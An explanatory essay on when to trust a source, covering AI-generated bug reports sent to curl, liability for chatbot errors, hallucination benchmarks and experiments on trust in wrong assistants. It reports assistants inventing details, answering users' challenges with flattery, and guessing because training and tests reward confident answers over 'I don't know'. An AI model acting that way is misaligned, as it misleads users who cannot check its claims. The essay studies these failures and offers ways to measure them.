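A source that nobody trusts yet has a different problem, because someone has to spend time finding out whether it is worth hearing. Physicists usually ignore amateurs with their own theories of physics, since finding the mistake in such a theory takes time and the chance that it is right is tiny. In a 2016 essay for *Aeon*, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder described selling consultations to these amateurs at $50 for 20 minutes.

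The $50 fee was the same whether the theory was brilliant or hopeless, so paying it showed only that the caller valued a physicist's attention, not that the theory was right. But the fee made the conversation worth Hossenfelder's time even if the theory had no chance of being true. The caller could benefit too, by learning what was wrong with the idea or what the existing theory said.

A fee like this suits a source that wants a hearing and can afford one. It works badly for a poor person with a correct warning. The listener may also come to depend on the income and encourage hopeless clients to keep paying. A deposit that the listener returns if the claim is right would be fairer to good sources, but the listener would then profit from deciding that the claim is wrong.

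### Curl's bug bounty

The free data-transfer program curl runs in billions of devices and applications. For several years, the curl project offered rewards to people who reported security vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit. Such a reward benefits a source that is right but does not penalize one that is wrong. If a report costs $1 to generate and the reward is $1,000, sending it is profitable on average as long as it has more than one chance in a thousand of succeeding.

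This did little harm when a plausible report took hours of skilled work to write. Language models removed the need for that work. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), slides for a talk, curl's lead developer Daniel Stenberg dissects a confidently written report in which the faulty function did not exist, the crash did not happen and the debugging session was made up. In January 2026, curl received seven submissions in one 16-hour period, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions*.

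Stenberg first tried less drastic remedies, which he described in a talk covered by LWN, a news site about Linux and free software. He made reporters declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked a little. Curl finally ended the bounty, and from 1 February 2026 it paid nothing for reports.

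At first this seemed to work. Later that month reports had fallen sharply, Stenberg wrote in *curl security moves again* (2026), though he wasn't sure whether the cause was the lack of rewards or a simultaneous move to a different reporting site. Curl returned to its old site, HackerOne, on 1 March, still without rewards. Reports then arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, but they were much better. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reported that by April 15% to 16% of them described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before the flood, and many others had found ordinary bugs. In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring, although every recent report had involved AI to some extent.

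After curl stopped paying a bounty, it received more reports, and they were more accurate. Better AI tools are a more likely explanation for both than the end of the bounty, which gave people less reason to send junk but can't explain either result. The tools improved within weeks of the bounty ending, so curl's experience doesn't show how much effect either change had alone.

Greater accuracy also didn't relieve the demand on maintainers' time. Assessing a report takes hours to days, according to Stenberg's slides, and he notes that better reports take longer. If 15% to 16% of reports identify real vulnerabilities, the maintainers assess six or seven reports for each one. With every key maintainer overloaded, curl changed its rules again. Stenberg explained in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that from 26 October, curl asked people to report low- and medium-severity problems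 in public so that outsiders could share the work, and kept only the serious ones private.

The latest test came from a single source, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In November it scanned curl's code at the project's request and sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the maintainers judged five to be vulnerabilities, 36 to be ordinary bugs, and three not to be bugs at all. They found the remaining one so wrong that following its advice would have created the weakness it warned about.

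The scanner was therefore right about 11% of its claims if the claim was "this is a vulnerability", and 91% if it was "something is wrong here". If Anthropic had staked £900 to win £100 on each one, it would have lost £35,500 under the first reading and made £500 under the second. The maintainers would also have settled the bet, and they had recently raised their standard for what counts as a vulnerability. A stake on such a claim is worth little unless both sides agree beforehand on what the words mean and who decides.

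Anthropic ran the scan on its own machines, but the maintainers had to sort the results. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote, and he said it would be reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial. Paying the maintainers for their time would address that complaint, even if it didn't make the reports more accurate.

### When penalties make experts less honest

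Economists have found two problems with trying to make experts careful by having them lose their reputations when they are wrong.

Experts may hide what they know. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, model an expert who has private evidence, makes a report, and wants to look well informed once the truth comes out. They show that this expert will almost never report the evidence truthfully, even though she has no stake in what the listener decides.

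The simplest case has two possible outcomes. Suppose everyone thinks a company has an 80% chance of doing well, and an analyst has private evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. If her evidence suggests the company will do badly, she lowers her estimate to 63%. An investor would like to know that. But if he judges her by whether her prediction comes true, she does better by predicting success, which she still thinks is more likely. She would also predict success if her evidence were favorable, so the investor learns nothing from her. In this example, honesty is possible only if the shared expectation is between 30% and 70%.

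In several of Ottaviani and Sørensen's examples, experts lean toward what people already expect, because a surprising forecast looks like it came from bad information. But experts who know how good they are want to exaggerate if the listener expects them to state their overall conclusions, since better experts tend to hold more extreme views.

A listener can avoid some of this by asking for probabilities and paying according to a proper scoring rule, such as the logarithmic score. The analyst would then expect to earn the most by saying 63%. This works only if the payment matters more to her than her next employer's opinion.

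The second problem is that experts won't admit ignorance. *I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2018) presents a model in which experts are either good or bad and some questions can't be answered by anyone. Good experts can tell whether a question is answerable and know the answer if it is, while bad experts know nothing. The decision-maker does better when an expert who doesn't know says so. For instance, on a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally likely, a cautious middle course is worth 0.75, while acting on a guess is worth 0.5 on average.

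Checking experts' answers against the facts never makes them admit ignorance. To see why, suppose that half of experts are good, half of questions are answerable, and everyone who doesn't know says so. Two thirds of the people saying "I don't know" will then be bad experts, so a listener will give a good expert who says it only a one-in-three chance of being good. If she guesses instead, she is right half the time, and the listener is then certain she is good. Even if a wrong guess convinced the listener she was bad, guessing would give her an average chance of one half in the listener's judgment, compared with one third for admitting ignorance.

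Backus and Little argue that the threat of a harsh penalty for wrong guesses isn't credible, even if with other numbers it might seem enough to deter guessing. A good expert facing an impossible question is in the same position as a bad expert, so a wrong guess can't prove that she is bad.

Checking whether the question was answerable does help. A good expert can tell when it wasn't, so a confident answer to an unanswerable question suggests a bad expert, and "I don't know" becomes a respectable reply. Backus and Little suggest having experts managed by other experts, who can recognize such questions. The manager could do something similar by describing a van whose symptoms fit two faults equally well. If a mechanic names one fault with 95% confidence, she has reason to doubt his judgment. The same incentive to guess arises in training language models, as a later section explains.

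Both results are mathematical, but real experts may care about honesty or about the people they advise. Reputation can also restrain a source whose problem is greed. In *Fool Me Once*, Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020) had groups of five investors decide whether to put money into projects on the recommendation of an adviser with better information. The adviser often gained from full investment even when the investors could not gain. Advisers still usually did not recommend projects that were certain to hurt investors. Fewer investors followed advisers who had given bad advice, even among new investors who had only seen the advisers' history.

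Cooper and colleagues also tried several ways to make advisers more effective, including letting investors verify the advice afterwards. Giving the advisers more accurate information helped by far the most. A manager whose mechanic has a bad scanner might likewise get more from buying him a new scanner than from fining him.

### Who pays when a tool is wrong

A program has no money or reputation to lose, so any stake has to come from the people who make it or use it. In 2022 Air Canada's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused to pay because its policy didn't allow this. It suggested to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) the tribunal rejected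 that argument, held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and ordered it to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but under its reasoning, the party best placed to prevent the error pays for it. Air Canada could test its chatbot against its own policy, while a grieving customer had no reason to think one part of the website was less reliable than another.

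Professional advisers can owe money for a tool's errors too. In 2025 Deloitte delivered a report on welfare compliance to the Australian government, under a contract worth about A$440,000. An academic noticed that it cited nonexistent research and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, in which it disclosed its use of a language model, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the report's recommendations hadn't changed.

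The refund covered part of what the government had paid. It didn't cover the time of the academic who found the errors, and it didn't show whether Deloitte's other reports were sound. A promise to repay the whole fee if an independent checker found an invented source would have been better evidence, because a firm that hadn't checked its references would be foolish to promise that.

The companies that make AI assistants mostly don't promise to make good the assistants' errors. OpenAI's standard terms of December 2024, for users outside Europe, capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the previous year. Under a cap like that, a user who acts on a costly error will usually bear most of the loss, or a business will bear it on behalf of its customers. The cap doesn't show that the company expects its answers to be wrong, since one bad answer could reach millions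 of people.

Insurance can cover a source's errors, but some insurers are wary. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI claims from general liability cover. Where an insurer does offer cover, the price can indicate how often it expects the tool to be wrong. If it charges £50 to cover each answer and pays out £900 when one is wrong, it must expect errors in fewer than about 5.6% of answers, or it would lose money. That estimate comes from a company that has money at risk and didn't build the tool. But once insured, the tool's maker loses nothing when the tool is wrong, unless its premium goes up.

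## When should you stop relying on a language-model assistant?

Language-model assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions by generating text, and their false answers can read as smoothly as true ones. Researchers call an assistant's plausible but false or unsupported statements hallucinations. The manager could in principle judge an assistant as she would her mechanic, by estimating how often it is right and weighing the effort of a check against the harm of an error. This is harder with an assistant because it answers questions on every subject, its maker can replace the model behind it overnight, and most users never learn which answers were wrong.

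### How often do assistants guess?

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test that separates confident errors from admissions of ignorance. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. Each question has one short answer, such as a name or a date, that only a specialist is likely to know. The models can't search the web and are told to answer only if they are confident, so a wrong answer is close to a confident error.

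In 2025, Jackson and colleagues tested 36 language models, giving one point for a right answer, taking one away for a wrong answer, and giving nothing for a partly right answer or an admission of ignorance. The score is the average multiplied by 100. A model that answers everything and gets half of it right scores zero, as does one that never answers. The leader, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and a model that never answered would have come fourth.

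The test also measures accuracy, which is the share of all questions that a model gets right, and the hallucination rate, which is the share of the remaining questions on which it gives a wrong answer instead of a partly right one or none. GPT-5 and Grok 4 both had an accuracy of 39% in 2025, but GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81% and Grok 4's was 64%. GPT-5 was wrong on about half of all the questions, because its 81% applies only to the 61% it didn't get right. These rates are easy to misread as the share of a model's answers that are false.

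Scores have risen quickly since then. In an Artificial Analysis ranking from earlier in 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came first with 33. In a later one, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 44. In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. On the new set, its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

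Fable 5.1 gets the most questions right, 68%. Its score of 46 implies that it gets about 22% wrong, so when it doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one about 70% of the time. Carbon's score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it gets about 59% right and 4% to 5% wrong. If we leave out partly right answers, about one in four of Fable's answers is wrong, compared with one in 14 of Carbon's.

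Whether Fable or Carbon is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The test's scoring suits someone who loses as much from a wrong answer as she gains from a right one. If she loses five times as much as she gains and can't check the answers, asking Fable 100 such questions would leave her about 42 points worse off than not asking, while asking Carbon would leave her about 36 points better off. Fable is the better choice only if she loses less than about half as much from a wrong answer as she gains from a right one, for example because she will spot most of the errors herself.

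A low hallucination rate isn't enough either, because a model that declines nearly every question it can't answer will rarely mislead anyone but may not know much. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the new ranking, at 4%, but it must get fewer than half of the questions right, or its score would put it in the top three. The lowest rate on the earlier ranking was 1%, for a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B.

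These figures exaggerate how often an assistant will be wrong in ordinary use. The test uses questions chosen because models find them hard, and most assistants can now search the web. Assistants answered most of Full Fact's daily questions correctly, for example. But nobody publishes an error rate for the mix of questions one person asks. Long answers also give an assistant more chances to be wrong. If an answer contains 20 independent claims and each is 93% likely to be true, there is a 77% chance that at least one is false.

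### Would you notice an assistant that was always wrong?

An error rate matters less if users notice the errors. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, by Cameron Jones and four colleagues, reports four experiments on whether people notice. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and said how sure they were. One question asked whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than a real billiard ball.

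Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model, and could change their answer after each conversation. On the first four questions, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how many participants then switched to its answer.

| | Right on all four | Right on two | Wrong on all four |
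|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1:** feedback after each question | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| **Experiment 2:** no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| **Experiment 3:** feedback | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| **Experiment 3:** no feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| **Experiment 4:** language model, feedback | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| **Experiment 4:** human adviser, feedback | 51% | 45% | not tested |

In Experiment 1, 123 students talked to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and learned the right answer after each conversation. The assistant was wrong on the first four questions. On the fifth, 61% still gave up their own answer for the assistant's. About 40% would have switched by chance, because the question was one they had been unsure about. Someone who started with a Beta(1,1) prior would have given the assistant a one-in-six chance of being right. Since there were only two possible answers, its disagreement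 should have made the students more confident in their own.

The students had noticed the always-wrong assistant's record. They rated their likelihood of following its advice in real life at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the always-right one. Many were still convinced by the fifth argument, which they seem to have judged partly on how persuasive it sounded. The gap between the always-right and always-wrong assistants was clear, but the half-right assistant's rate of 80% was not reliably different from either.

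Experiment 2 repeated this with 128 students who got no feedback, and the assistant's record made no difference. But during the first four conversations, when the assistant disagreed with them, an always-right assistant persuaded them 83% of the time and an always-wrong one only 53%. They rejected many individual false claims without concluding that the assistant was a bad source.

Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. To make the fifth question harder to get wrong, it used the one each student had been most confidently right about, with an average confidence of 95%. The assistant then argued for the wrong answer. Among students who got feedback, 21% gave up the right answer if the assistant had always been wrong before, compared with 67% if it had always been right. A good record therefore made people easier to mislead. Without feedback, the figures were 48%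 and 38%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Some students in Experiment 3 saw only a one-line hint with the assistant's answer and no argument. Far fewer of them switched, at most 25% in any group. When given feedback, they also followed the always-right hints more than the always-wrong ones (25% versus 6%), so the effect of a track record didn't depend on conversation.

Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisers, other participants given the same instructions to argue for an assigned answer. Over all five questions, people ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with the humans 65% of the time. The gap was there on the first question, before either adviser had a record. Of the people who disagreed with GPT-5 on that question, 83% switched, compared with 50% of those who disagreed with a human. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high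 and falls when people see errors, instead of growing as they see successes. However, the human advisers often had to defend an answer they didn't understand, so this wasn't a fair comparison between a model and an expert.

These rates don't measure how often ordinary errors fool people. The researchers told the models to be as persuasive as possible and let the models make false claims. An assistant that is merely mistaken may hedge, and it often agrees with the user instead of opposing her. The participants earned nothing for being right, and all five conversations took place in one sitting. The finding about feedback is more likely to apply to ordinary errors, since ordinary hallucinations also come without any warning that they are false. People in the betting experiment described earlier learned to distrust a system after a run of confident errors, but they saw the result of every bet.

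Knowing the subject helped a little. Across the experiments, people who were 90% sure of their answer were about 17 percentage points more likely to accept a true argument against it than a false one. Among people who were 50% sure, the difference was about one point. But 45% of answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong, and self-rated expertise in a subject didn't predict better resistance to false arguments. People who enjoyed thinking hard resisted the assistant slightly better.

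### What users check when nobody corrects them

Outside an experiment, users have to check an assistant's answers themselves to get feedback. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who ranked survival equipment, summarised an article and planned a trip with an assistant's help. They planted plausible errors in the assistant's answers and counted how many ended up in each person's work.

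People who let few errors through tended to read the task carefully first and to edit what they pasted. Those who let many through skipped the initial reading, copied whole sections and kept going back to the assistant. Some hesitated over a false claim, asked the assistant about it, and then accepted it anyway. The study found only correlations, so it doesn't show that reading the task first would have helped careless users catch errors. People who understood the task better may also have needed the assistant less.

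Asking the assistant whether it is sure is a poor check because the answer comes from the source in doubt. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Harvard study in which Boston Consulting Group staff challenged answers they believed were wrong. The model responded with more persuasion, including flattery. Axios also mentions the opposite reaction, an immediate apology followed by another error, but neither reaction shows which answer was right.

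Companies often warn users to check an assistant's answers, with mixed results. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies. In one, a standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes had no effect on how far medical students followed its diagnoses. Links to sources and visible contradictions reduced reliance on wrong answers. Explanations without sources could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers, perhaps because they make an answer feel complete without making it easier to check. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising than general warnings, but few studies had tested them.

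Warnings worked better in Vicente and Matute (2026), *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*. Participants classified images of invented tissue samples with help from an AI that made systematic errors. They followed its errors less when told it was wrong 20% of the time than when told it was right 80% of the time, though the two statements mean the same thing. A general warning about errors and bias also helped. But in the third experiment, people who used the AI with the warning still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

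That last result resembles the case in which the decision rule favors dropping a source because the fallback is better. The task was easy enough for people to do well alone, so the AI could help them only a little, and its errors could only make them do worse. Switching it off would have been more useful to them than a warning.

Whether people check an assistant's output also depends on who bears the loss. Axios cites a March 2026 paper that found service workers failed to check AI-generated content mainly because nobody was watching for the errors. They behave like the employee in the earlier model who saved effort by handing everything to an AI while the employer bore the loss from its mistakes.

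### Errors that show and errors that stay hidden

Experienced users disagree about how far to rely on assistants. In a public online discussion when GPT-5 was still fairly new, one user said he consulted them for almost everything substantial he wrote. He trusted them somewhat less than a colleague but, as with a colleague, didn't verify every fact. Another user had used an assistant for a research project in February 2025. After reading more without one, he decided it had given him a very misleading picture of the subject, and he stopped using assistants for open-ended learning.

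Others agreed with the second user. One had found so many errors in spot checks that she used assistants only to find things people had written. Another pointed out that people will usually admit they don't know when you ask about something mildly specialised, such as seventeenth-century Spain, while assistants rarely do. In his own field, reproductive biology, he often got summaries that were out of date, or vague ones that felt satisfying but contained little.

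The first user was setting up a recording studio and used assistants to find camera and microphone settings. He estimated that they made things up about half the time, including menus that didn't exist, but he still found them much more useful than a search engine. If a menu wasn't there, he uploaded a photograph of the screen and asked again.

His example and the research project differ in how errors come to light. A user who tries a false claim about a camera menu on the camera finds the error within seconds. A reader gets no such feedback from a summary that gives too much weight to a minor theory or leaves out the study that changed everybody's mind, and finishes it feeling better informed. The second user discovered his mistake only because he read more, and someone who stopped at the summary would have reported a success.

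The task explains only part of the disagreement. The first user also argued that assistants may invent details but won't invent the basic structure of a field, such as how bankruptcy law works, because they have absorbed the way experts talk. He said an assistant had recently helped him understand the rough outline of data-centre security. In the second user's experience, the rough outline was the part that had been wrong. Newer models may account for some of the difference, since the first user thought they had improved a lot in six months. But he gave no sign of having checked his understanding of data-centre security against an independent source, so his satisfaction is weak evidence that it was right.

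Participants also argued about whether some subjects are safer than others. One thought that every subject has questions, close to the standard ones, where an assistant will start to make things up and a non-expert won't be able to tell. If so, a run of right answers to textbook questions is weak evidence that the assistant will get a slightly odder one right. A user deciding how far to rely on an assistant should therefore include some odd questions in her checks.

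### Two tasks, two decisions

The decision rule from earlier explains how both users could be right about their own work. Suppose the camera user needs 12 minutes to find a setting in the manual, but only two to ask an assistant and try its answer. If the answer is wrong, she has lost two minutes and turns to the manual. With an assistant that is right half the time, she spends eight minutes on average, four fewer than with the manual alone. Asking saves time on average as long as the assistant is right more than one time in six.

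This holds only if trying the answer reveals the error. Some settings, such as one that saves the sound at too low a quality, seem to work but ruin the recording. For those, she should make a short test recording and listen to it before the musicians arrive.

Now suppose she needs to understand an unfamiliar area of research, such as the causes of a certain kind of engine failure, before she spends the firm's money. A correct summary from the assistant is worth £300 to her, and acting on a misleading one would cost £600. Checking the summary properly means reading many of the papers, which would take £150 worth of her time. Alternatively, she could read a specialist's review article, which is worth £200 to her after subtracting the value of the time it takes to read.

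Checking the summary isn't worthwhile here, because it costs £150 and a correct summary is worth only £100 more than the review article. She should accept the summary unchecked only if there is at least an 89% chance that its overall picture is right, and otherwise read the article. At 80%, the summary is worth £120 to her on average, £80 less than the article. She has no good way to know whether the chance is 80% or 95%, since she has never found out whether earlier summaries misled her.

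If no review article exists, the assistant becomes more attractive. Suppose her fallback is then worth only £50. She should check the summary if its chance of being right is between 60% and 77%, and accept it unchecked if the chance is higher. People often turn to assistants when they have nothing better, and then it can be reasonable to use one that is less reliable than a specialist.

She can also break the job into parts where mistakes are easy to spot. She can ask the assistant for the names of review articles, the technical terms specialists use and the main points they disagree on. If an article doesn't exist, she will find out in a minute. If it does, she can read it and ask the assistant to explain the passages she doesn't follow, with the text in front of her. This is close to how the user who treated assistants as search engines worked, and it avoids relying on the assistant for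 the overall picture.

Omissions need a separate check because verifying what an assistant wrote doesn't reveal what it left out. Axios reports on a Yale study in which AI drafts of medical notes often left out important details, such as how long the patient had had symptoms. To find an omission, the user has to compare the summary with a complete record or with a list, written beforehand, of what it should cover.

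### Keep a separate record for each task and version

The manager wouldn't judge her mechanic's brake work by his record on electrical faults, and an assistant's record can vary even more from one field to another. Jackson and colleagues tested models in six fields and found that the leaders came from three different companies. General ability was also a poor guide. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model, did better on their test than several newer models that were stronger at most other things.

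A record of an assistant's answers should also include the version that gave each one. The software researcher Martin Monperrus has logged how many false statements various models make about him, with the exact version and the date he asked. GPT-5.1 got two facts wrong and Claude Opus 4.5 got none. One version of Qwen replied only that it knew of no widely recognised person by that name, which he counts as a different kind of failure. This tiny sample on one unusual subject isn't enough to rank the models. But Monperrus knows the correct answers, so he can grade each response immediately and repeat the test whenever a new version appears.

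How long the model reasons before it answers also matters. Many assistants let the user choose this, and Artificial Analysis ranks the same model separately at different settings. The user may not know which model is answering, as with ChatGPT's voice mode and the word "seventeen".

Search access affects both how many errors an assistant makes and what kind. Without search, an assistant depends on what it learned in training, so it is more likely to be out of date or to invent a detail. With search, it can find the current answer but can also repeat a false claim from a bad page, as several assistants did in Full Fact's tests. Someone who checks only answers with links will learn little about how accurate the assistant is without search.

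Separate records each contain few checks. Three kinds of question, two versions and two search settings make 12 records, so 60 checks spread evenly would put only five in each. Starting from Beta(1,1), five right answers out of five give an expected accuracy of 86%, which is too uncertain to justify much reliance. A user can start a new record with some evidence by including an older record at a fraction of its weight. If the previous version got 45 of 50 questions right and she counts those results at a tenth of their weight, the new version starts at Beta(5.5,1.5), an expected accuracy of 79%. Ten right answers in a row would raise that to 91%.

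The figure of one tenth is a guess. She should give old results more weight after a minor update than after a switch to a completely new model, and ignore them if she doesn't know what changed and an error would have serious consequences. She can save effort by keeping records only for kinds of question that she asks often or where a wrong answer could do serious harm.

In each record, the user should separate wrong answers from "I don't know" responses, as the AA-Omniscience test does, because she can take unanswered questions to another source.

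If the assistant's record on one kind of question falls below the lower limit in the decision rule, she should stop using it for that kind and keep using it for the rest. She should also stop where an error would be serious and hard to notice and checking isn't practical, unless she has good evidence that the assistant meets the higher standard for unchecked use. A new version is a reason to retest the assistant with questions whose answers she knows, as described earlier for the mechanic.

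### Can you tell how much time you are saving?

All these decisions require an estimate of how much time the assistant saves, and people can get that badly wrong. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial with 16 experienced software developers. They worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. The developers expected the tools to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed the tools had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI.

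If a task would have taken the developers two hours without AI, it took them 143 minutes with it, but they thought it had taken 96. They were experts in the code and saw each result, yet they still believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Typing less may have felt like saving time, even though they spent that time writing instructions, waiting and correcting the output.

The trial doesn't show that AI slows developers down today. It was small, with a margin of error that put the slowdown anywhere from 2% to 39%, and it used tools from early 2025 on projects where it was hard for AI to improve on the developers' own knowledge. METR began a second trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, but both margins of error included no effect.

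METR had little confidence in the new figures, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. If those were the tasks on which AI helped most, the trial understated the benefit. METR thought developers were probably gaining more from AI than a year earlier, but that it needed a different way to measure how much.

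The developers' reluctance to work without AI isn't good evidence that it saves them a lot of time, since those in the first trial had also believed it was helping. They may value the tools for other reasons, such as making dull work more pleasant. That is a real benefit, but a manager who pays for the tools to get work done faster should count it separately.

A user can run a small version of METR's trial on herself. Before each task, she writes down how long she expects it to take, then tosses a coin to decide whether to use the assistant. She times everything, including checks and later repairs, because double-checking can use up the hours an assistant saves, as Axios notes. If her times typically miss her estimates by about half, a comparison of ten tasks with the assistant and ten without will have a standard error of about 22 percentage points, so she could detect that the assistant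 had halved her working time but not that it had saved her a tenth.

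## How should an assistant handle its own errors and unreliable sources?

Users could skip many of their checks if assistants told them which answers were guesses, but assistants often don't. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

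### Why assistants guess

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes confident errors to the way most tests of language models reward guessing. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the question asks for someone's birthday, a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has no chance. Developers who train and select models for high scores will therefore end up with models that guess. Human experts who want to look competent have a similar reason to avoid admitting ignorance.

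Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 questions. The first leaves the other 40 blank, while the second guesses and gets ten right. The usual marking gives the first model 60 points and the second 70, even though the second made 30 false claims. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know".

They propose that each question should come with a stated confidence level, t, and that a wrong answer should lose t/(1 − t) points. A model with a chance p of being right then gains p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) points on average by answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. If t is 75%, the penalty is three points, so the guessing model's score falls to 70 − 90, or −20, while the cautious one keeps its 60. If t is 90%, the penalty is nine points, the same odds as the mechanic's bet of £900 against £100.

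*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini declined many questions and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower. The paper also tests a simple remedy on four leading models from different companies. Each model answered every question twice and declined if it judged its two answers inconsistent. This reduced both errors and accuracy in all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

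The marking explains why models keep guessing, but the false answers originate earlier, when a model first learns to predict text. That text mentions the capital of France many times, but it may give a private person's birthday only once, in an obituary, and the model can't work out the date from anything else there. Under simplified assumptions, Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage, even if everything in the text is true. Later training can still teach it to decline to answer.

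Tests can't fully explain why later training doesn't do this. Developers choose what to train for, and three of the four people who wrote the 2025 paper worked for a developer. Leading models differ widely in how often they guess on the AA-Omniscience test, which suggests that developers have some freedom. Raters' preferences matter too. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, so a model can earn better ratings by sounding sure.

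### Does a stated penalty change what assistants do?

Telling a model that wrong answers will be penalized may not stop it from guessing. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested models by stating a penalty for wrong answers and then raising it. The models mostly kept answering, even when declining would have scored better, and explicitly instructing them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

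But the models' confidence was often informative. Scores on a very hard exam improved when the researchers applied the penalty rule themselves, using each model's stated confidence to discard answers that weren't worth the risk. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that an older model, GPT-4o, declined more often when it was less confident, and was equally likely to answer or decline at about 77% confidence. Models may therefore use their confidence to decide whether to answer, but not adjust how much confidence they require when the stakes change. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), one earlier study found that telling models to abstain changed their behaviour more than the size of the penalty did.

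A user should therefore apply the threshold herself. In the earlier example, she would accept an unchecked research summary only if it had at least an 89% chance of being right. She can ask the assistant for a percentage and compare it with 89%, instead of telling it to answer only when it is sure enough. She first needs to test it on questions whose answers she knows, to see whether the answers it rates 90% likely to be right are right about nine times in ten. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a penalty encourages a model to decline but doesn't ensure that it estimates its chance of being right accurately.

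### Answering with doubt

Declining to answer also has a drawback, because an unsure model is often right. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that models can't separate their right answers from their wrong ones well enough to remove the errors without losing a lot of good answers. In their simulation, a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate has to withhold 52% of its right answers to get that rate down to 5%.

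The simulated model's confidence is a weak guide to which answers are wrong. If we pick one right and one wrong answer at random, the right one has the higher confidence about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Yona and colleagues found that published figures for real models mostly lie between 70% and 85%. At 85%, the model would still withhold about 28% of its right answers, and that share falls below 5% only when the 85% rises to 95%.

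One proposal is that a model should answer but express doubt when it has some. This is part of metacognition, which here means being aware of one's own uncertainty and acting on it. "I'm confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I'm not sure" that it might well give a conflicting one. A developer can check this without knowing the right answer by asking the same question many times. If a calibrated model is 60% sure of each of 100 answers, about 60 of them will be right. Users get those 60 if the model gives all 100 answers and marks them as doubtful, but lose them if it withholds all 100.

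The value of a doubtful answer depends on how much it costs to check. As with the mechanic who admitted his doubts, a diagnosis with a 60% chance of being right is worth following up if a check costs £10 but not if it costs £25. Yona and colleagues don't count an error as a hallucination if the model expressed suitable doubt, but that distinction does little to help someone who can't afford the check.

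The proposal also can't catch errors that a model makes consistently. If a model gives the same wrong date every time, its confident answer will accurately reflect its low uncertainty. Yona and colleagues accept this and say that fixing such errors requires better knowledge. It is hard even to get models to express the uncertainty they do have. Later training tends to make them overconfident, and a model may learn to hedge whenever a question mentions something obscure, regardless of how uncertain it is. A fixed set of training examples also goes out of date, so it may teach a model to say "I don't know" about a fact it has since learned.

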